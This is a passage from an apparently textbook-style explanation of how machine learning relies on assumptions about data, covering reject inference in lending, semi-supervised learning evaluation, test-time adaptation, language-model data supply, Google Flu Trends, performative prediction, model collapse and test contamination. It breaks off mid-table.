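Importance weighting needs inputs from deployment, and training on a mixture of old and new cases also needs the correct outcomes for some of those inputs. Other methods have their own requirements, and researchers define standard problem settings by the data a developer is assumed to have. In the table, a domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, and data are labelled if they include the correct outcomes.

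| Setting | Data the developer needs | Data the developer can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | Labelled training data with the same distribution as deployment | Anything collected in deployment |
| Fine-tuning for a new domain | A trained model and some labelled deployment data | The original training data |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | The original labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data | Outcomes from deployment |
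| Domain generalisation | Labelled data from several training domains | Any deployment data |
| Semi-supervised learning | A few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones, all from one distribution | Labels for most cases |
| Adaptation during use | A trained model and a stream of unlabelled deployment cases | The original training data and any new outcomes |

Most methods also have settings that developers usually choose by measuring error on labelled validation data. If those data come from the deployment domain, the developer is using outcomes that are not included in four of the six rows.

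### Loans that were never made

A lender finds out whether someone repays only after making the loan. It trains its next model on the applicants it accepted, but uses it to judge everyone who applies. Outcomes arrived two years late in the British loan study, and they never arrive for rejected applicants. Hand notes that this problem is so common in consumer lending that it has its own name, reject inference. The term also refers to the usual remedy, inferring how the rejected applicants would have behaved.

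How much the missing outcomes matter depends on how the lender made its decisions. If it used only the inputs in its records, then accepted and rejected applicants with the same inputs are equally likely to default. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random", and for the lender this amounts to assuming covariate shift. But if loan officers also turned people down because of court judgments that are not in the records, accepted applicants are less likely to default than rejected applicants with the same recorded inputs, and the outcomes are "missing not at random". In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out that lenders can seldom tell which situation they are in.

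Even if outcomes are missing at random, funded and declined applicants may not overlap. Lending Club, an American lending platform, applied a minimum credit score in 2014. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reports that the lowest score among its funded loans was 662 and that 66% of the declined applications had lower scores. Reweighting the funded loans cannot show how people with a score of 600 would have repaid.

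Reject inference fills the gap with an assumption. Suppose that among applicants with similar scores, a lender accepted 100, of whom 10 defaulted, and rejected another 100:

| Method | Assumption about the rejected applicants | Default rate for all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | They are as risky as the accepted ones | 10% |
| Parcelling | They are riskier by a factor the analyst chooses, here 2 | 15% |
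| Labelling all rejects as bad | They would all have defaulted | 55% |

The lender's records are compatible with all three. Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can reject inference ever work?*, concluded that the distribution of the rejected applicants cannot help without additional assumptions. The assumption has therefore been explicit in the literature for more than thirty years, but it still cannot be tested. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that if rejection depended on the unseen outcome, the inference relies entirely on expert judgement and nobody can check whether the model is appropriate.

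### Lending at random

The most direct remedy is to lend to some applicants regardless of their scores. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, and Kozodoi and colleagues used the resulting loans to test nine methods for correcting for the missing outcomes. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the random loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans Monedo had approved in the normal way.

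Monedo historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random sample is typical of all applicants, then between 73% and 84% of those it would normally have rejected would have gone bad. Labelling every reject as bad would be wrong for roughly a sixth to a quarter of them.

The table shows how some of the methods did on the random loans. The last column gives the share of bad loans among the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

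| Treatment of rejected applicants in training | AUROC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by a cut-off on the old model's score | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweight the accepted applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Only four of the nine methods ranked better on average than ignoring the rejects, and three of those barely did. The clear winner was Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, bias-aware self-learning, which labels only a carefully selected part of the rejected group. They found that labelling all the rejects adds so many wrong labels that the model gets worse. The test covered only one lender and was run by the method's inventors, and even they describe the potential of reject inference as modest. According to *Reject Inference*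 (2025), some researchers attribute any benefit to pure chance, while others expect moderate gains.

The missing outcomes harmed testing more than training. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUROC from accepted applicants alone, the estimate was typically off by about 0.12. They reduced this error to about 0.01 by including the rejected applicants, drawing each one's outcome at random according to their estimated risk, and averaging over many draws. This method also assumes that the risk estimates are roughly right, but in simulations, even badly distorted estimates gave a more accurate evaluation than leaving out the rejected applicants.

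Lending at random needs no such assumption, but it is expensive. At the rates above, Monedo's 1,967 random loans included about 530 more bad ones than the same number of ordinary loans would have. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) describes a cheaper source of evidence for mortgages. Nearly all rejected mortgage applicants have other debts, so the researchers used credit reports to see who had fallen behind on any of those debts 24 months after applying. This still assumes that people who miss payments on a credit card or car loan would also have missed them on a mortgage. That is plausible, but many people pay their mortgage before their other debts.

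### Looking for a variable the lender ignored

A more formal statistical solution for outcomes that are missing not at random uses a "shadow variable", a characteristic recorded for all applicants that helps predict repayment but had no effect of its own on the lender's decision. If accepted and rejected applicants differ on this variable, after allowing for their other characteristics, the difference can only come from the variable's link with repayment. Statisticians can therefore use the difference to estimate how strongly the decisions depended on repayment itself.

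Bücker, who had co-written a 2013 analysis of this kind, re-examined it. A German bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The analysis used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because this had almost no effect on acceptance. But it had almost no connection with repayment either. It scored 0.33 on a standard measure of predictive strength, where researchers usually want at least 10.

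None of the bank's 13 characteristics met both requirements. Only the credit bureau score was above 10, and it had one of the largest effects on acceptance. In the 2013 estimate, a good borrower's odds of acceptance were 939 times those of a bad borrower. Bücker's recalculated range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and even this range may not be as reliable as its nominal 95%. At Lending Club, all six recorded characteristics affected acceptance.

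These failures occur because a lender that wants to predict repayment will use any characteristic that helps. A characteristic it ignores therefore probably adds nothing to the prediction, which would make it useless as a shadow variable. Bücker proves a version of this for lenders that choose the best available scoring rule. The proof doesn't cover information that the lender lacked when it made its decision, so a variable from another source might still work.

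A more cautious option is to assume a limit on the unrecorded selection. Bücker supposed that among existing customers with identical records, a good application was at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one. Nine characteristics looked statistically significant in a model of accepted customers, but under this weaker assumption only one, the lowest credit bureau class, still had an effect whose direction was clear at the 95% level.

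Inputs can also be missing because someone decided not to collect them. A hospital record contains only the tests that doctors ordered, and ordering habits differ between hospitals. Developers often discard the pattern of missing tests because they expect it to change. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, tested this practice on intensive care patients. They trained models to predict death from 21 laboratory tests in patients admitted on weekdays, then applied the models to patients admitted at weekends. A network that also learned which tests doctors would order and when handled the change better than models that ignored the pattern. However, the difference between weekdays and weekends is probably smaller than the difference between hospitals in different countries.

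### Unlabelled data that match the labelled data

Labels are often expensive, so semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled cases together with many unlabelled ones. Pseudo-labelling, for example, uses the model's own confident predictions as labels for further training. Consistency regularisation penalises the model for changing its prediction when an image changes slightly.

Researchers used to test semi-supervised learning methods by taking a fully labelled collection and discarding most of the labels. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) pointed out that this procedure supplies two things a real user may lack: unlabelled images guaranteed to belong to the same classes as the labelled ones, and a validation set that keeps its labels. In many papers using SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, researchers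 trained on 1,000 labelled images but chose their settings using about 7,000 more, although anyone who had 8,000 labels would train on most of them.

The formal definition of the problem included only one of these assumptions, that labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution. The unstated assumption of a large validation set was a by-product of how researchers had built the tests.

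Oliver and colleagues first compared the methods using the same network and 1,000 tuning trials for each. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained on 4,000 labelled images alone had an error of 20.3%. Pseudo-labelling reduced it to 17.8%, and the best semi-supervised method to 13.1%. The methods helped less than some earlier papers had reported, partly because those papers had compared them with poorly tuned models trained on labelled data alone. One paper had reported an error of 34.9% for such a model.

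Oliver and colleagues then tested unlabelled images whose classes did not all match the labelled ones. They trained models to distinguish six kinds of animal, using 400 labelled images of each and unlabelled images from four classes, and varied how many of those four were among the six animals. When the classes matched poorly, adding unlabelled images could make a model worse than one trained without them. This makes sense for a method that rewards confidence, because it teaches the model to label a lorry confidently as one of the six animals. The researchers did not retune the methods for this experiment, and say that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

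The small validation set also made it hard to tell which method was better. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring a model's error to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 labelled cases, but the best methods often differed by less than a point. On SVHN, two of them had errors of 5.65% and 5.63%. A more realistic validation set, a tenth the size of the training set, would have had 100 images and a margin of 13.6 points. Hoeffding's margin is pessimistic for comparing two models on the same images, since an unusually hard set raises both models' errors. Oliver and colleagues therefore also measured the differences between methods directly, but these were still too noisy to identify the better one.

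A model pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger labelled collection, and fine-tuned on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 images had an error of 12.1%, lower than any semi-supervised method on the same network. Removing the ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10 raised the error to 12.9%, still about as good as the best semi-supervised method. The same approach did not work convincingly for house numbers. Pretraining avoids the need for matching unlabelled data but requires a related labelled collection.

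Large pretrained models have since made this alternative much easier to use. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting a small part of such a model on the labelled images alone often matched semi-supervised methods. Other researchers kept the unlabelled data but dropped the assumption that it contains only the labelled classes. In *OpenMatch* (2021), Saito, Kim and Saenko trained a model to detect and exclude unlabelled images from unfamiliar classes.

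### A well-mixed stream of cases

Some systems keep adjusting a model while it is in use, which is called test-time adaptation. The model receives no new outcomes, so it has to learn from the inputs alone. Many methods use batch normalisation, in which a network subtracts from each internal measurement its average over a batch of cases, then rescales the result. If fog shifts a measurement by the same amount in every image, subtracting the new average removes that shift.

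This works if each batch contains a typical mixture of cases. Suppose a measurement is usually +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and fog lowers it by 3 for both:

| Batch of foggy images | Average | Dogs after subtraction | Cats after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half dogs, half cats | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| 90% dogs | −2.2 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| 90% cats | −3.8 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Only dogs | −2 | 0 | none |
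| Only cats | −4 | none | 0 |

When a video contains an even mixture of dogs and cats, subtraction restores the original values exactly. But if one video shows only dogs and another only cats, both animals end up at 0, and this measurement can no longer distinguish them, because the subtraction has removed the difference between the animals along with the effect of the fog.

*NOTE* (2022) identifies this problem and a second one. Many methods also train the model to make more confident predictions on the new cases. During a long run of dogs, the model can become more confident simply by predicting "dog" more often, and it may then misclassify the next cat.

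The assumption that a stream is well mixed was easy to overlook because shuffled test images satisfy it. It fails in ordinary use because consecutive frames from a camera tend to show the same things. Döbler, Marencke and colleagues (2024) report in *Diversity-aware Buffer for Coping with Temporally Correlated Data Streams* that many existing methods perform poorly when the order of the cases is not random.

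Both papers propose storing a selection of past cases that resembles a well-mixed stream. If a camera records 900 frames of dogs and then 100 of cats, the latest 64 frames are all cats, but a balanced store of 64 could contain 32 of each. *NOTE* combines such a store with a form of normalisation meant to detect and correct for a badly mixed stream. Döbler and colleagues choose stored cases for both variety and balance, and give more varied cases more weight in training. They report stable adaptation across many kinds of image damage and natural change in tests based on ImageNet.

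To maintain a balanced store, the system has to keep past inputs, which may be impossible with private medical images. It also has to balance them by predicted class, because it doesn't know the true classes, so a model that mistakes cats for dogs will fill the store unevenly. Equal proportions may also be wrong for the application. If 1% of a clinic's patients have a disease, a store in which half the patients have it is no more typical of the clinic than a run of healthy patients.

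### A growing supply of human text

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that developers should increase the size of a language model and the amount of text it learns from in equal proportion. By this rule, a hundredfold increase in computation calls for about ten times as much text. The experiments used each piece of text at most once, which the paper listed as a limitation. Anyone who extended the rule to much larger models was assuming that enough fresh text would exist.

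Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated when it would run out. They published *Will we run out of data?* in 2022 and revised it substantially in 2024:

| Published | Supply | When developers would use all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | High-quality text, such as books and scientific papers | Probably before 2026 |
| 2022 | Lower-quality text | Between 2030 and 2050 |
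| 2024 | All public human text, about 300 trillion tokens | Between 2026 and 2032 |

The forecast date moved partly because the definition of usable text changed. By 2024, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful for training as curated collections, so it made less sense to forecast a separate date for running out of high-quality text. The size of the supply is also very uncertain, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Both forecasts assumed that training sets would keep growing in line with past trends.

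Developers can also use the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* and found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. With *U* tokens of text and *R* repetitions after the first pass, it is approximately

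equivalent fresh text = *U* + 15.4 × *U* × (1 − e^(−*R*/15.4))

| Total passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × *U* |
| 4 | 3.7 × *U* |
| 16 | 10.6 × *U* |
| 40 | 15.2 × *U* |
| No limit | 16.4 × *U* |

Four passes over 300 trillion tokens would thus be about as useful as 1,100 trillion fresh ones. But the formula may not hold for the largest language models, which have far more parameters than the roughly 9 billion in the largest models tested.

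Text that exists may also be off limits. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains used in common training collections. Many site owners publish a file called robots.txt, which tells automated programs what they may collect. Within about a year, new restrictions in these files covered at least 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection, and at least 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. The files are requests that a developer can technically ignore, but one that respects them loses more good text than the overall figure of 5% suggests.

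Developers have increasingly supplemented human text with text written by models. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of about 36 trillion tokens, including trillions that earlier Qwen models had generated. Rewriting existing text can also work better than repeating it. In tests for *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten passes over the original text gave about 24% accuracy on factual questions, while one pass over ten rewritten versions gave about 29%. However, training on model-written text can carry one model's errors into the next.

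The range in Epoch AI's later forecast began in 2026. Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens, not all of them human text, equal about an eighth of the estimated supply. At least one major developer was therefore still far from using everything in 2025. The unused text is less valuable than its size suggests, because developers select the most useful text first and site owners have restricted some of the best sources.

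## Assuming that nobody changes the source of the data

Data can keep arriving for years while their meaning changes. The company that owns the source may redesign it, people may react to a model's predictions, or other models may start writing the text that a new model learns from. Anyone who fits a model to old records assumes that such changes will not happen or will make little difference.

### Google Flu Trends

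Every week, a network of American doctors reports what share of patient visits are for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the figures one to two weeks later. Google can count searches within about a day, so in 2008 it launched Google Flu Trends to estimate the CDC's figures before they came out.

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) tested how well each of the 50 million most common queries in the United States, on its own, tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions. They ranked the queries and found that the top 45 together gave the best estimates for held-back weeks. The final model had a single input, the share of all searches that used one of those 45 queries. On 42 later weeks that they had not used to select the queries, its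 estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 is a perfect match.

With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions), some queries were bound to match the flu data by coincidence. The top 100 included searches about high school basketball, whose season overlaps with the flu season, and number 81 was "oscar nominations". All of the top 45 had some connection with flu, but even a medical query's score can depend partly on the time of year. Ginsberg and colleagues also warned that they could not be certain how people would search during a pandemic, and that searches by worried healthy people might inflate the estimates.

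When a flu pandemic began in the spring of 2009, Google Flu Trends picked up only 3% of the first wave's excess illness, by the measure used in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013). *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) traced part of the problem to the choice of queries. Nearly half of the model's search volume concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people searched for these less than the number of doctor visits would have suggested. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the CDC's figures closely.

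Cook and colleagues could not determine why people searched differently. This flu spread in spring and summer, when ill people may use different words. People with mild symptoms may also have been quicker to see a doctor, which would raise the CDC's figure even if no more people were ill. Google launched a new version in September 2009 with about 160 queries, most containing the word "flu". Its correlation with the first wave was 0.945, compared with 0.29 for the original, but the new version's training data included the first wave.

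The new version of Google Flu Trends later made the opposite error, with estimates that were too high. Between August 2011 and September 2013, they were above the CDC's figures in 100 of 108 weeks, according to *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). For one week in January 2013, the new version estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, more than double the CDC's 4.52%.

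### News coverage or a redesigned search page

Google's engineers blamed the news. In their account, Copeland, Romano and colleagues, in *Google Disease Trends*, suggest that heavy coverage of the 2012–13 flu season led worried people to search. Google had a filter for sudden spikes in searches, which usually last three to seven days, but it did not catch searches that stayed high all season. Google had also kept the 2009 model unchanged because it had been doing well. The engineers calculated what other models would have estimated for the worst week:

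| Source of the estimate, week of January 13, 2013 | Share of visits for flu-like illness |
|---|---|
| CDC | 4.52% |
| Flu Trends as published | 10.56% |
| Same method, retrained on data from 2003 to 2012 | 8.21% |
| Elastic Net, which gives each query its own weight and limits the weights | 5.82% |

Retraining alone would have removed only about 40% of the excess, while Elastic Net would have removed nearly 80%. However, Google already knew the CDC's figures when it made this comparison.

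Lazer and colleagues doubted the news explanation. The bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic had also received heavy coverage, but the model had performed relatively well in those periods. In the first week of 2012, a year before the worst error, the estimate was already about 65% too high.

In an earlier article, they had proposed that the likely causes included Google's changes to its search service, a weak method of selecting terms, and the decision not to use recent CDC figures. Google announced in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". If a search page suggests flu treatments to everyone who looks up flu, searches for treatments will rise even if no more people are ill.

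The evidence for this explanation was indirect. Lazer's team found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. A redesign could produce that pattern, but so could public worry about flu. Google never published the model's list of queries, so outsiders could not check whether it included those searches. A direct test would have compared searches by people who did and did not see the new suggestions, but only Google could have run it. The objections to the news explanation are fairly strong, but they do not prove that the redesign was responsible.

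A later case is much clearer evidence that an owner can change data. Google told users of its Health Trends service that from July 18, 2022, it would draw on a more comprehensive sample of searches, and that the change would apply to all data from January 1 of that year. Myburgh happened to have downloaded weekly figures for 421 topics in 30 countries in June, and downloaded the same weeks again after the change. *Infodemiologists Beware* (Myburgh, 2022) reports that the median correlation between the two versions was about 0.96 for each year from 2019 to 2021, but only 0.26 for the first months of 2022.

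The searches had already happened, so the difference must have come from Google's sampling. Google also draws a new random sample every day, but the close match for earlier years shows that this usually has little effect on the figures. Most of the new figures were higher, and a researcher who had missed the announcement could have mistaken them for growing public interest.

Google does not always announce such changes. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) reports that the number of zeros in the researchers' data rose by 40% at the start of 2024. To protect users' privacy, Google reports a zero when there are too few searches, so the researchers suspected another update. Adding the raw search data to a forecast of flu hospitalisations made the forecast worse. After they grouped similar queries, smoothed the figures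 and removed long-term trends, the same data improved the forecast's accuracy by 58% nationally.

### Correcting the estimates with late official figures

Flu Trends' errors tended to persist from one week to the next, which made them easier to correct. If the CDC's latest figures show that the model was four points too high two weeks ago, it is probably still too high. Lazer's team calculated that Flu Trends was off by an average of 0.49 percentage points, while a forecast based only on old CDC figures and the time of year was off by 0.31. Combining the two reduced the average error to 0.23.

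Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, tested a similar correction on the disastrous 2012–13 season. It reduced the mean squared error from 5.75 to 0.62, a fall of 89%, although the paper's abstract gives it as 80%. Squaring exaggerates large errors, and the root mean squared error fell by about two-thirds. They also defend Flu Trends against some of its critics, who had compared it with the CDC's final figures. Doctors' reports arrive late, so health officials at the time had only provisional figures, which also contained errors.

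This correction works whether the error comes from the news, a redesign or something else, but it assumes that the error changes slowly compared with the delay in the official figures. If Google redesigned its search page today, the correction would not account for the effect until the CDC published this week's figures.

Google adopted the idea for the 2014–15 season. In *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, Stefansen (2014) announced a model that would take in CDC figures as the season progressed. Kandula and Shaman found that this model was not a marked improvement on earlier versions. In *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), Google announced that it would stop maintaining its own flu site and support research institutions instead.

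### Predictions that change the outcome

When Flu Trends launched in 2008, the *New York Times* printed one of the search queries the service used. Copeland and colleagues write that searches for that query increased immediately, and that publishing the full list would probably have made the service useless. People's knowledge of the model had changed its data.

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. The inputs can change too. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), loan applicants rearrange their finances to get a better credit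 score.

Under the i.i.d. assumption, the data come from the same distribution whichever model is in use. Performative prediction instead associates each model with the distribution that would result from deploying it.

Economists faced this problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still come true even if people react to it. Suppose an election forecast influences voters, but a small change in the forecast changes the vote only slightly. A forecast of 0% for a candidate cannot be too high, and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low, so some forecast from 0% to 100% must come true after its publication.

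Retraining can sometimes find a prediction that remains correct after the platform acts on it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes the videos with high predictions. Suppose people watch a video for an average of 10 minutes plus half of the published prediction. Before the platform promotes it, they watch for 10 minutes, so the first model predicts 10. The promotion raises the average to 15, so the next model predicts 15, which raises the average to 17.5. The predictions approach 20 minutes. At that point the prediction is correct, because people watch for 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 minutes.

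Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from 20 by 0.5, the strength of the feedback. Other strengths give different results:

| Minutes added by each predicted minute | Successive predictions | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approach 20 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Grow without limit |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Grow faster and faster |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Approach 6.67 |
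| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternate forever |

The negative values are more natural for traffic, where a prediction of long delays keeps drivers away and so shortens the delays.

The founding paper of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2020), gives a general condition for retraining to settle down:

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. Training minimises the loss, which is a penalty for prediction errors. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves as the settings change, and β is an upper limit on how much its slope changes when the data move by one unit. If the condition holds, each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the video, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the distance at least halves each round. The paper also shows that the condition cannot be loosened in general.

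### What a stable model hides

Once the platform's prediction reaches 20 minutes, it will pass a test on held-out data. But half of those 20 minutes come from the promotion, and nobody can tell from data collected at that point how long people would watch without the promotion. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models generate never contradict their predictions.

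A stable model also need not be the most accurate one available. Suppose viewing times become more scattered as the platform promotes the video, so their variance is twice the prediction. With a prediction of 20, the average squared error is 40, all of which comes from the scatter. With a prediction of 16, the average viewing time is 18, so the prediction is two minutes too low, but the average squared error is 2² + 32 = 36. Retraining would move the prediction back towards 20. The error is lower at 16 because viewers become more predictable, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as opposed to learning.

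Hardt shows that the early rounds of retraining can reveal the strength of the feedback. The predictions 10, 15 and 17.5 rose by 5 and then by 2.5, so the strength is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The part that does not depend on the model is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 minutes. This calculation works only if the response has the simple form above and viewers' tastes do not change in the meantime.

He also shows that a penalty on large predictions can stabilise strong feedback. With a feedback strength of 1.5 and a penalty that halves every prediction, the predictions for the same video approach 20 minutes instead of growing without limit. People would then watch for 40 minutes, twice the prediction. However, the prediction for a video that people would watch for 5 minutes without promotion would settle at 10, so the model still ranks the two videos correctly. A correct ranking may be all a platform needs, but a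 hospital often needs to know the risk itself.

### Medical predictions that doctors act on

The purpose of a medical prediction is often to change the outcome. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, doctors want to know a patient's risk of an illness in time to prevent it. If they do prevent it, a prediction of high risk looks wrong.

Consider two hypothetical models, each of which flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to die. One identifies patients who really are at high risk, and the other picks patients at random:

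| Model and response | Deaths among the 100 flagged | Deaths among the other 900 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful model, doctors ignore it | 40% | 5% | 0.70 |
| Useful model, doctors treat flagged patients successfully | 5% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Random model, doctors ignore it | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Random model, doctors withhold intensive care from flagged patients | 60% | 20% | 0.60 |

Using the useful model saves 35 lives, after which it looks no better than guessing. The random model looks better than before once its use has caused 40 deaths. In the last row, doctors who see flagged patients die may trust the model more and give up on such patients sooner.

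Retraining can make this worse. In records collected after the successful treatment in the second row, patients like those the model flagged rarely die. A new model trained on these records would stop flagging such patients, and if doctors then stopped treating them, their death rate would rise again. The same risk arises if doctors act on the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts and a hospital then retrains the model on the resulting records.

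A hospital can separate a model's accuracy from its effects most directly by showing doctors its predictions for some randomly chosen patients and hiding them for others. Researchers can then compare the hidden predictions with those patients' outcomes under ordinary care, much as Monedo's random loans showed how applicants it would normally have rejected repaid. Comparing outcomes between the two groups also shows whether the model helps patients. But hiding the alerts may be unethical if doctors already have good reason to think they save lives. The hospital can at least record which treatments doctors gave because of an alert, so that developers of a later model can distinguish patients who did well because they were treated from those who were at low risk anyway.

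### Models that learn from other models

Text written by one language model can end up in the training data of the next. Some developers include it deliberately, as Alibaba did with Qwen3, but it also gets in when they collect web pages without knowing who or what wrote them. The worry is model collapse, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines as a gradual decline in performance when models train repeatedly on their own output.

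Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with experiments published in 2024. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes their basic set-up, in which each generation of a model trains on data that the previous generation produced. Successive generations gradually lose information about the real data.

Rare facts are especially likely to disappear when models are trained on the output of earlier models. Suppose that one sentence in a collection of 1,000 mentions a rare disease. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, which replace the originals. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the next model cannot learn that it exists. If each later model repeats this process, the chance that the disease has disappeared after five generations is about 73%. Random sampling alone causes this loss,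 since each model learns the frequency in its data perfectly.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that this result depends on discarding the old data. If developers keep the human text and add each model's output to it, the sentence about the disease stays in the collection. The paper proves for a simple statistical model that the error keeps growing when new data replace the old data, but levels off when they are added to it.

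A simpler case shows why. Suppose each model learns only the average of some quantity and then generates as many new examples as there were real ones, scattered around its estimate. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of random error to the last. With accumulation, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data, so its random error shifts the average by a tenth as much and adds a hundredth as much to the expected squared error:

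| Generation | Squared error if data are replaced | Squared error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The error in the last column never exceeds about 1.65 times that of the first model, even though only 1% of the data are real by generation 100.

Developers who replace their data could also limit the error by making each new set larger. In this example, sets of 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on times the original size would be enough, but sets of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on times would not, because the error would build up in proportion to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, which grows without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* studies more generally how fast the data must grow and finds that the growth must be even faster if the models' estimates are biased.

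Fresh human text also reduces bias. Suppose people use a certain word in 1% of sentences, but a model uses it in 3%. If half of each new training set comes from people and half from the previous model, the next three models will learn frequencies of 2%, 1.5% and 1.25%. The calculation is the same as for the video, except that human writing replaces the 10 minutes and the share of machine-written text is the strength of the feedback. Even if 90% of the text came from the previous model, the excess over the human frequency would shrink by a tenth in each generation, apart from random error. Hardt analyses such mixtures and uses them to explain why training on model-written text can remain stable.

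These results cover only some meanings of collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* studies errors that grow without limit, which it distinguishes from related problems such as loss of variety and the amplification of one model's quirks. A model could therefore avoid unlimited error and still write more monotonously than people do.

Accumulation also requires a supply of human text. A collection made before language models were common will always contain what people had written by then, but nothing about later events. A developer needs recent text to cover a new disease or programming language, and may not be able to tell which of that text people wrote.

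## Assuming that a test is new to the model and resembles its use

Researchers with a small, curated data set could easily keep test cases out of a model's training. Developers now train their largest models on much of the web, and nobody has read all of that material. The training data may include any published test, along with thousands of similar cases.

### Drawings among the photographs

ImageNet, the standard training set for image recognition in the 2010s, contains about 1.3 million images, most of them photographs. Researchers built tests from drawings, paintings and clip art, which they call renditions, to find out whether models trained on ImageNet could recognise objects in other styles. The models did much worse on renditions than on photographs.

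CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, did far better, and many researchers concluded that it could handle unfamiliar styles. But it was trained on a vast number of captioned images from the web, which is full of drawings, so the styles may not have been new to it.

In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found exact or near copies of many test images in CLIP's training data. They then took LAION, a public collection of web images, removed the images most similar to the test images, and trained CLIP again on the rest. CLIP still did well on the tests, so copied examples explained little of its success.

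However, a drawing can share the style of a test image without being a copy of it. If someone deletes every near-copy of a test sketch of a violin, millions of other sketches remain in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls this domain contamination, as distinct from sample contamination, and measures its effect.

They began by sorting images by hand, including 19,000 from LAION-200M, a version of the collection without duplicates. An image with realistic fine texture counted as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition. They labelled mixed and unclear images as ambiguous. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, with a strict setting at which 98% of the images assigned to a style in a validation set belonged there. Because the strict setting leaves most images unsorted, its percentages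 are minimum estimates:

| Training collection | Images | Renditions, strict setting | Renditions, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
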